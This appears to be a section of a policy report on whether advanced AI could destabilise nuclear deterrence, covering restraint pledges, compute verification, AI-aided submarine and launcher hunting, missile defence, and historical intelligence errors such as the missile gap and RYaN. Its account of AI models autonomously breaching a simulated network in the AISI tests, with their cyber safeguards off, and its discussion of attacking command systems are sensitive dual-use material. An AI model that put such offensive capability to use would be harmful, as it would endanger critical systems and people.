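Supporters of restraint expect AI to develop more gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and expects many discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing before they make a country stronger. On that view, A never faces a single moment at which it must act or lose everything. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model.

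Rendall and colleagues also find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They point out that even Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that American talk of a race will start one, but they are unsure whether that race would end in preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them fighting a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and leaders who could see an intelligence explosion under way might take the same risk.

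Mazarr calls his proposal "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's progress, and protect its infrastructure and population against all kinds of AI-enabled attack. They could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and he relies mainly on resilience. A could not make this promise while threatening sabotage, so it would have to choose between Resilient Equilibrium and MAIM.

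The pledge protects B, which has the AI programme that A might attack. B would have to offer something in return, and Mazarr suggests visible restraint in using new AI-based capabilities. The last of Mueller's three approaches, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is to make peace more attractive. B could also do this by being open about its AI projects or sharing technology.

B would find it hard to be open about its data centres and protect them at the same time. Hiding them would make them safer but would frighten A. Letting inspectors in would reassure A but also show A's planners where to aim. A believable promise from A not to attack would make it safer for B to be open, which is the best reason for the two countries to make their promises together.

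| Promise | Made by | What the other side could check | What it could not easily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack the other's AI projects | A | Whether A has attacked openly | Covert sabotage |
| Not to use AI to destroy or dominate the other | B | Laws, published rules and weapons already in service | What B would do once it was far ahead |
| Not to train AI above an agreed scale without notice | Both | Chip purchases, large data centres and power use | Hidden computers and more efficient methods |
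| To share research on AI safety | Both | Whether the methods work | Results that the other keeps back |
| To leave nuclear launch decisions to people | Both | Public doctrine | Software inside the command system |

Rendall and colleagues put most hope in shared safety research. No country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such knowledge also shows good will and requires no inspectors.

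It would do less for A's main worry, which is an AI that works exactly as B wants. Better methods of control would make an accident less likely, but they might also give B more confidence in a plan to disarm A.

### Making the promise believable

B's promise not to abuse its future strength faces the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what could make such a promise believable. In their paper, the United States is in B's position, as the country likely to get ahead. Its rivals might fear that it would use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They think such an advantage may well be impossible, but the fear of it could still lead to war.

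They identify two difficulties. First, the shift in power could make today's penalties for breaking a promise trivial. A fine of a hundred billion dollars would mean little to a country whose economy AI had multiplied many times over. Second, B's present leaders may be sincere, but their successors may not be, and the prospect of overwhelming power might change the present leaders too.

In Patell and Guest's model, B can't prove its good faith by spending heavily on a gesture of peace, because a B that planned to dominate A would be just as willing to do so. An aggressive B would even have more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping A from acting until B's AI was ready. A promise can work if B would lose something by breaking it, such as its reputation. But in the basic version of the model, that loss has to be at least as large as everything an aggressive B would gain from domination,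 and reputations are rarely worth that much.

Most measures Washington could take soon are therefore modest. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more say over the use of force and over secret weapons programmes. Even these measures need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not cover a first strike by automated weapons, which could be carried out without troops and within a week.

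Patell and Guest also describe three bolder schemes, which they say lie far outside what the United States would accept today:

- **Escrow.** B keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. If B attacks A, the host country seizes or destroys them. B might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack two places at once.
- **Active shields.** B builds weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked. A would have to be sure that nobody could fool the sensors and that B had no ordinary weapons in reserve.
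- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike by B triggers a mechanism that locks or destroys some of B's own key assets. A false alarm could be disastrous for B, and B might build new systems without the mechanism.

None of these would fully reassure a government that felt certain of being trampled. More hopefully, Patell and Guest argue that real governments will not be certain. Suppose A would lose 100 if B trampled it and expects to lose 30 by attacking B first. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that B would then get it, and an 80 per cent chance that B would use it to trample A. The combined chance is about 34 per cent, so A expects to lose about 34 by waiting, and attacking looks slightly better. If modest measures by B cut the chance that it would use its advantage to trample A to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls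 to about 25 per cent and A does better to wait. If A had been sure that a decisive advantage was possible and that B would get it, B would have had to cut that chance to below 30 per cent.

B's promise may also need to last only until A can protect its own arsenal. A might do this by catching up in AI, or by finishing a force of submarines and decoys that it trusts.

### Checking what the computers are doing

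One objection to all these promises is that A could not tell whether B was keeping them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI often work the same way and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make the two distinguishable, for example by requiring separate hardware for military systems. But a country that wanted to hide its military AI would have little reason to join.

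Miles Brundage, in another chapter, proposes monitoring computing power instead. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a handful of companies such as Nvidia in the United States and TSMC in Taiwan, and which run in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Each chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has and what most of them have been doing can work out how much "dark compute" is left for secret projects. Abecassis would also set MAIM's red lines at chip production and large concentrations of computing power, because outsiders can see them.

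Suppose B has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of them. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips 90 days to train, the 30,000 missing chips would need 300 days, and A might hear of the project in that time. But if B's researchers found a method ten times as efficient, the same chips could train the model in 30 days. Inspectors would then have to account for about 99.7 per cent of B's chips to give A the original 300 days. Rendall and colleagues see no lasting solution, since better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

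Brundage acknowledges other limits. A country can rent or own computers abroad and disguise who controls them. If China builds its own complete supply chain, foreigners will find it harder to count its chips. Observers outside a data centre probably can't tell whether the work inside is civilian or military. He hopes special hardware could confirm that a system still had certain properties without revealing the rest, much as nuclear inspectors combine visits with satellite pictures and monitors at the gates. Such technology is at an early stage, and past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. He thinks inspectors could cover the most advanced systems but never the many smaller ones.

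This leaves a large gap in A's case. B would need vast computing power to train a powerful model, but perhaps much less to have that model study A's submarines, and this study could look like any other work on the same chips. By counting chips, A could learn that B was building a new model, but it would learn little about what B had asked its existing AI to do.

If inspectors catch B cheating, Brundage suggests cutting off chip supplies, imposing sanctions or switching off chips remotely, with military action by a group of states in extreme cases. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because B would have broken a standard that everyone knew beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to push governments into agreeing on much the same system of inspections and enforcement. The proposals still differ on security, because MAIM works only while leading AI projects are easy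 to get into. Brundage wants both countries to make theirs very hard to steal from or tamper with, since each would benefit from the other's security, as it does when the other guards its nuclear weapons well.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brundage counts the agreement among the early steps towards a norm of human judgement over the use of force. It included no inspections, and verifying it would require each country to let its rival examine its most secret software.

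Biden left office two months later, so the promise soon had to last through the kind of change in government that worries Patell and Guest. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues cited assurances from several nations that humans would stay in control, but doubted that every nuclear power would keep to them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic "dead hand", and a weaker state that was losing ground, much like A, might want something similar. If A's leaders came to believe that B could kill them before they gave an order, they would have a strong motive to break this promise.

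The statement also allows B to use its AI for most of what A fears. B could use it to track submarines, design interceptors and choose the best time to attack without breaking its word, as long as a person gave the final order.

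## Whether AI could make a disarming strike possible

If AI makes it possible, B could build the means to disarm A while still keeping its word about human control of nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks a country with a big enough lead in AI could do this in the 2030s. Fearon disagrees, arguing in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that AI is unlikely to make any leader confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy mostly agree with Fearon, but they worry that AI could improve faster than governments can respond.

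Fearon argues that if we assume an AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is adequate, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere. He calls this kind of argument Calvinball, after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligent machine could not do. For instance, it could not break the laws of physics, and it could not predict next week's winning lottery numbers because nobody could give it the information it would need.

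### Finding submarines

In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the sea surface that radar satellites can detect. A few satellites would detect wakes only occasionally, but Pimpale expects a large constellation to be able to watch the oceans almost continuously, at night and in any weather. The satellites would still lose track of submarines, so B would also need underwater drones to follow them. Today's drones operate poorly on their own, but he expects AI to improve them. AI could also combine the radar data with sonar, magnetic measurements and intercepted messages, and perhaps recognise patterns that human analysts would miss. B could do most of this with existing science, but would need far more equipment than any country has been able to afford.

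Winter-Levy thinks the sea is the main obstacle. B would have to search tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so B would have to rely mainly on sonar. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the water distorts it. Shipping is also making the oceans noisier, and navies are making their submarines quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

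Most underwater drones cannot stay out for long or communicate secretly over long distances. B would also have to put some sensors in contested waters, where A could sabotage them. A could jam the others, or play recordings of submarines to create false contacts. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least another 20 years.

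Both accounts could be right. A method that works in some conditions would let B find some submarines some of the time, which would help a great deal in an ordinary naval war. But to disarm A, B would have to find all of A's submarines at the same moment and sink them before any could fire.

### Finding mobile launchers

Searching for launchers on land is closer to what AI already does well. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, but AI could go through them all. China parades its launchers in Beijing, so B would have plenty of photographs for training a system to recognise them. B could also bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, without knowing its exact position. Winter-Levy thinks AI might make that area many times smaller, which would leave B more warheads for other targets.

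Countermeasures can be very simple. Lalwani mentions crews that park under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. Driving faster also helps, because doubling a launcher's speed in open country quadruples the area it could have reached since B last saw it. With radar satellites, B could see through darkness and cloud, but it would still have to deal with tunnels and convincing dummies. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale expects satellites and AI to locate most moving launchers, but concedes that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

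He thinks B's best chance would be a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries have only a few submarines at sea, so B would know where to find nearly all of A's other nuclear forces. But B could hardly build the rest of what it needs in secret. A would notice thousands of new satellites and could respond by dispersing its launchers and sending more submarines to sea. B's task would then be much harder than the one it had prepared for.

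### What a computer could not work out

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, sees a deeper obstacle to both searches. According to Fearon, Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that results in theoretical computer science rule out the "sensor fusion" a disarming strike would need, even on a quantum computer. Sensor fusion means combining partial reports from many instruments into one picture. The computer has to decide which reports describe the same object, and the number of possible answers grows very quickly as sensors and objects are added. If three sensors each report the same 20 vehicles, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the reports. Good software does not have to try them all, but A can keep making the problem harder by adding decoys.

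Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist, and there are reasons for caution. Such results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases and often rest on unproved assumptions about what computers can do. B might need only a good approximation, or it could buy better sensors that leave fewer possibilities to consider.

Lalwani also cites Geist's suggestion that the defender could use AI to plan its deceptions, an argument that does not depend on the limits of computing. If B's system reported that it had found every launcher, B's leaders would have to consider whether A had used AI to deceive them.

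Choosing patrol routes at random, as Fearon suggests, also keeps B's AI from predicting them, but B can still search for a submarine once it has sailed.

### Disabling command and control

B would have more time to find A's weapons if it first disabled A's command system, so that nobody could order their use. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 components, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. AI would be of little help against some parts of such a system. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if B found them.

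Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to help with a disarming strike, and also the hardest to assess. They might blind A's warning system or delay its orders. Pimpale thinks B probably couldn't hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but might confuse or delay A's leaders, or make them doubt what their sensors show. Fearon adds that A could eventually repair its command system, so B would still have to destroy A's weapons or overthrow its government before then. A cyberattack would therefore only give B more time for the other parts of the strike.

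AI became much better at hacking during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness.

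According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the simulated network in every run they completed, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two newer models also ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

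Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models had help: their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 per cent on challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "elite" category. Criminals and other attackers have so far used AI mainly to work faster. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but that none exploited new kinds of weakness.

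A nuclear command system would be a very different target from a simulated company. AISI has generally started its simulated attacks once the intruder has access to the network, which an air gap is meant to prevent. The models could also make mistakes without consequences, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An intruder in A's command system would probably have to stay hidden for a long time, and if A discovered it, A might think a nuclear attack was beginning.

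B would have to disable many networks at once. These run on different software and frequencies, and some may not be digital. Winter-Levy notes that B could not practise on the real networks and would have to rehearse on a model of A's system, which would be only as accurate as B's knowledge of a very secret network. Even if B disabled every network, A might still retaliate. British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain orders to retaliate if an attack has destroyed Britain.

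Isolating a system does not guarantee its safety, however. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that was cut off from the internet. AI's limits have also been short-lived. In its first tests, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. AISI warned against reading much into the failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI later reported that a newer version had completed both simulations by May.

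The defender may be slower to benefit from AI. A senior NCSC official warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The problem would be worse for A, whose engineers would have to check every change to nuclear software very carefully.

But hacking could also make B less confident that a disarming strike would work. The strike would depend on thousands of B's own computers, and A might have hacked some of them. If a missile failed in an exercise, B's generals might not know whether to blame a fault or an intruder. Fearon suggests that, when both sides have similar abilities, this doubt could slightly favour peace, because it makes any complicated operation riskier to begin.

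### Missile defence and cheap production

If some of A's weapons survived this, B would have to shoot down whatever A launched. Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the scheme viable. The United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. He thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands more on the ground and put about 100,000 in orbit.

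He bases his forecast that military hardware will cost about a tenth as much by the mid-2030s on how much of the current cost is labour that AI could replace. He examined the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales took another 21 or 22 per cent. Most of that spending is on office work that AI could do. Such work is also part of the reason components are expensive. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military equipment also requires extra paperwork and staff with security clearances.

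These figures support a large saving, but not obviously a tenfold one. If AI did all the research, development and administration for nothing, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, they would also have to cut the remaining costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects some of those costs to fall, because they include engineers' pay and overpriced components. But people would still have to do the welding and assembly, since his forecast does not rely on better robots.

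A tenfold saving would also be too small in his example of the interceptor and the $1 million missile, where the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and B would spend more than A whenever it had to fire two interceptors at one missile. His longer essay does predict savings of "orders of magnitude". But if A had similar AI, its missiles would become cheaper too, and the old price ratio would return. The argument therefore works only if B has a very large lead in AI.

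The interceptors would also have to work. According to Lalwani, a defence against land-based missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, track what may be hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. If cheaper production cut the price to a tenth, the system would cost $17.5 billion a year, which a superpower could easily afford. Cheap production would therefore threaten the smallest nuclear powers most.

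Larger powers could add warheads and decoys or find other ways to deliver their weapons. A could even alter its missile tests in advance so that B's AI learned to look for the wrong signs. Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike.

Physical experiments would also slow B down. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If tests take a fifth of a programme's time and AI cannot shorten them, the programme can go at most five times as fast. Pimpale estimates that B would need two to five years to prepare a strike after gaining a sufficient lead.

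### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose A has 100 separate targets and B has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, B's chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. There is also a 37 per cent chance that exactly one target survives and a 26 per cent chance that more than one does. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

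| Assumption | Chance that no target survives |
|---|---|
| B has a 99% chance against each target | 37% |
| B has a 99.9% chance against each target | 90% |
| B must complete four steps for each target, each with a 99% chance | 2% |
| B has a 99% chance against each target it attacks, but mistakes 2% of real targets for decoys | 5% |
| B has a 99% chance on average, but all failures have the same cause | 95% |

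The four steps might be finding a launcher, following it, getting a weapon to it in time and destroying it. Fearon expects a real attack to involve thousands of uncertain steps, counting all the equipment and people that would have to work as planned.

Decoys reduce B's chances of a successful disarming strike even if its weapons are as good as before, because B does not attack real launchers that its AI mistakes for decoys.

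The last row assumes a 95 per cent chance that B's whole system works perfectly and destroys every target, and a 5 per cent chance that a hidden fault lets a fifth of them, about 20, escape. The average number of survivors is still one, but the calculation that seemed to protect A depended on each target having an independent chance of surviving.

B's leaders could not be sure which row applied to them. They could test a missile, or try to find one of their own submarines, but a hidden fault might show up only in a real attack. Fearon contrasts such an attack with an air traffic system, which people can observe and correct as it operates. An AI could simulate the attack millions of times, but every simulation would depend on assumptions about A that nobody could check. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

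### Why an imperfect strike might still tempt B

With good missile defence, an attacker could tolerate missing some of its rival's missiles in a first strike. Suppose A has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and B has 44 interceptors like those of the United States. If A fired everything, B could expect to stop about 24 missiles, and 76 would get through. If B struck first and destroyed 89 of A's missiles, it could fire four interceptors at each of the remaining 11. Assuming that the interceptors failed independently and A used no decoys, each missile would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and B would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11.

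One surviving submarine could ruin this plan. If it carried 200 warheads, a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let through two on average. Missile defence would therefore help B much more if its strike missed a few silos than if it missed a submarine.

Strategists disagree about how much a partly successful disarming strike would be worth. Winter-Levy describes the usual academic view that even if only a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the devastation would make it meaningless to say the United States had won. American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Its supporters add that an enemy who believes in this difference will take American threats more seriously. Engineers can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much damage a particular leader would accept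 in a particular crisis.

Pimpale thinks better accuracy would also make a first strike easier to contemplate. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that the attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Governments have been willing to start wars that deadly. But B would still have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an untested plan. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack.

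### Reliable, more likely or merely feared

AI might make a disarming strike reliable, only improve its chances of success, or do neither and still make leaders fear one. The evidence for these possibilities differs a good deal.

There is little evidence that AI will make a disarming strike reliable. Pimpale's case is an engineering forecast, and the hacking tests cover only one part of the task. A very sudden advance in AI would be the best reason to reconsider. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a jump from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months could change their conclusions, but they expect B's armed forces to take much longer than that to test and adopt what the AI invented.

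The case that AI could improve the odds is much stronger, partly because ordinary technology has done so before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The assumptions had to be very generous, because even a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each silo independently would have given the United States only a 25 per cent chance of destroying them all.

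Fearon agrees that AI could improve B's chances if A's forces stayed as they are. If B only used AI to get more information from the pictures and signals it already collects, A might not learn that its launchers had become easier to find, and so might be slow to respond. Winter-Levy thinks such hidden improvements could open the most significant windows of opportunity.

Leaders may fear a disarming strike even if AI cannot make one possible. In the same volume, Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right, and Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) offers some evidence that governments respond to perceived weakness. It describes the United States, China and Russia as upgrading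 their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. But it does not attribute those upgrades to AI, so they show how governments might react to a fear of AI without showing that governments already have that fear.

Fearon thinks a belief in better odds is unlikely to lead the leaders of B, the side with the advantage, to plan an attack in peacetime, because few political aims would justify the risk. He worries more about the two sides' fear of each other in a severe crisis or the first days of a war.

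## How states judge a rival's AI, and what they do when unsure

In a crisis, A's leaders would act on what they believed about B's AI, having judged it from outside. Counting B's chips would give them some idea of how large a model B could train. They would learn little from the count about the methods B's engineers use, since one researcher can carry an important idea in their head. They would learn even less about what B's armed forces do with a finished model.

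### An inspection with an invitation

A 2026 case gives some idea of how much an outsider can learn even with the developer's help. Between August and October, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at the American company Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, a level of cooperation that a foreign intelligence service could hardly expect.

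METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. Scores on its main measure, an index combining many tests, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Suppose state A had to plan its defences knowing only that its rival B's progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9. After three years, B would have made somewhere between 3.3 and 8.7 years' worth of progress at the old rate.

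METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI's own help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of it. A government that monitored Anthropic only by counting its chips would therefore have missed the acceleration. Testing Anthropic's released models might not have helped much either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one sudden jump. Scores from the company's unreleased models do not fit that reading.

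The public learned much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny describes the missing material as including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A's planners would want these details because they would help them judge how soon B's next models will arrive and how good they will be.

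Even if spies had stolen the unredacted evidence, it would not have settled the matter. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Lorica also notes that the evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers, but hunting for submarines is not such a task.

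Official statements can also mislead without being false. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A foreign analyst who had only the public report would have been too confident that the company was still below that threshold, and possibly wrong.

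B's armed forces would have more to hide than Anthropic, a company that wanted an outside assessment, and A would wonder whether B had shown the inspectors everything. Partway through, even Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. A would care a great deal about the equivalent figure for B's armed forces.

A must also judge how good its own AI is. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that superintelligence has no fixed threshold that guarantees victory to the first country to cross it, and that the outcome depends on the size of the gap between the two countries' AI. If A's AI is nearly as good as B's, A might be able to find the weaknesses in its own forces before B can use them. So A's leaders could overestimate the danger by overrating B's AI or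 underrating their own.

### The missile gap

Governments have guessed at hidden weapons before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American intelligence estimates in 1958 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest figures. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a "missile gap", partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he could not explain his doubts without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won.

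Satellites then began to photograph much more of the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States, not the Soviet Union, had a large lead.

The United States responded to fear of a missile gap by building up its nuclear forces, not by attacking. It sped up the Minuteman missile and Polaris submarine programmes, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines. Fear of a gap was only one cause. Eisenhower had started both programmes, and Kennedy's government kept buying after it knew that the gap did not exist, partly because of bargaining with the armed services and Congress. Still, the mistake led to a larger and more expensive arsenal.

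A could make the same mistake about B's AI, but would find it harder to correct. A Soviet missile of the 1950s needed a huge launch site and a railway line to supply it, so a good enough camera could show that most of the predicted missiles did not exist. Photographs cannot rule out that B has found a better way to combine sonar recordings.

### A computer that kept score

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model to warn Soviet leaders if their country was falling dangerously far behind. The model became part of a larger programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The fullest public description comes from a secret review that the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in 1990 and the US government released in 2015.

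According to the review, the model had 40,000 weighted elements, covering military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It fixed American power at 100. Soviet experts considered their country reasonably safe at 60 and preferred 70, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the armed forces were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40. That claim comes from intelligence reporting, so it deserves more caution than the score.

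The other half of RYaN relied on people. In 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, ordered a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officers abroad watched for lights burning late in government buildings, unusual blood donor drives and changes in senior officials' movements. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, which encouraged Moscow to ask for more.

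In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1990 review records that Soviet commanders put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. It concludes that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Few people dispute that RYaN existed, that its officers sent such reports or that some Soviet forces went on alert.

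Whether Soviet leaders really expected an attack is disputed. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they did not, and that much of their alarming talk was propaganda. The historian Simon Miles reached a similar conclusion from former Warsaw Pact archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that the Soviet military understood that Able Archer was an exercise and that RYaN was still taking shape at the time. A list of 292 warning signs in East German files dates from November 1984, a year after the exercise. Those who think the fear was real cite Gordievsky's testimony and the unusual alert, but the public record does not establish that the computer's score or the officers' reports caused that alert.

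The Soviet Union watched its rival more closely and raised the readiness of some forces. By the mid-1980s it had also put its partly automatic "dead hand" retaliation system into service. It did not strike first, although its model showed its position weakening every year. The Soviet assessment of that decline may have been more accurate than the earlier American belief in a missile gap.

RYaN had no equivalent of the satellite photographs. Its officers could report possible signs of an attack, such as a lighted window, but nothing they reported could show that an attack was not coming. A's intelligence services could now use AI to gather far more signs than the KGB's officers did, and to update a score every hour instead of every few weeks. But if they were told to look only for signs of danger, they would make the same error sooner.

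### How much an alarm should count

Leaders who receive the same warning may react very differently, depending on how likely they already thought the danger was. Suppose A has a method that raises an alarm in 90 per cent of cases where B has a workable plan to disarm A, and in 20 per cent of cases where B does not. These rates are invented, and A could not measure them, because nobody has ever had such a plan. After an alarm, A should multiply its earlier odds that B has such a plan by 4.5, so its conclusion depends on those earlier odds.

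| Belief before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 19% | 52% |
| 20% | 53% | 84% |

In the earlier comparison of A's options, a strong strike looked better than waiting once the chance of being disarmed passed 19 per cent. After the same single alarm, a government that started at 1 per cent would be far below that threshold, while one that started at 20 per cent would be far above it.

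The last column assumes that the two alarms are independent, but RYaN's were not. When a dozen embassies answer the same questionnaire, a dozen worrying replies may provide little more evidence than one. Two AI systems could likewise agree because they were trained on similar data, and A's leaders might mistake that agreement for confirmation.

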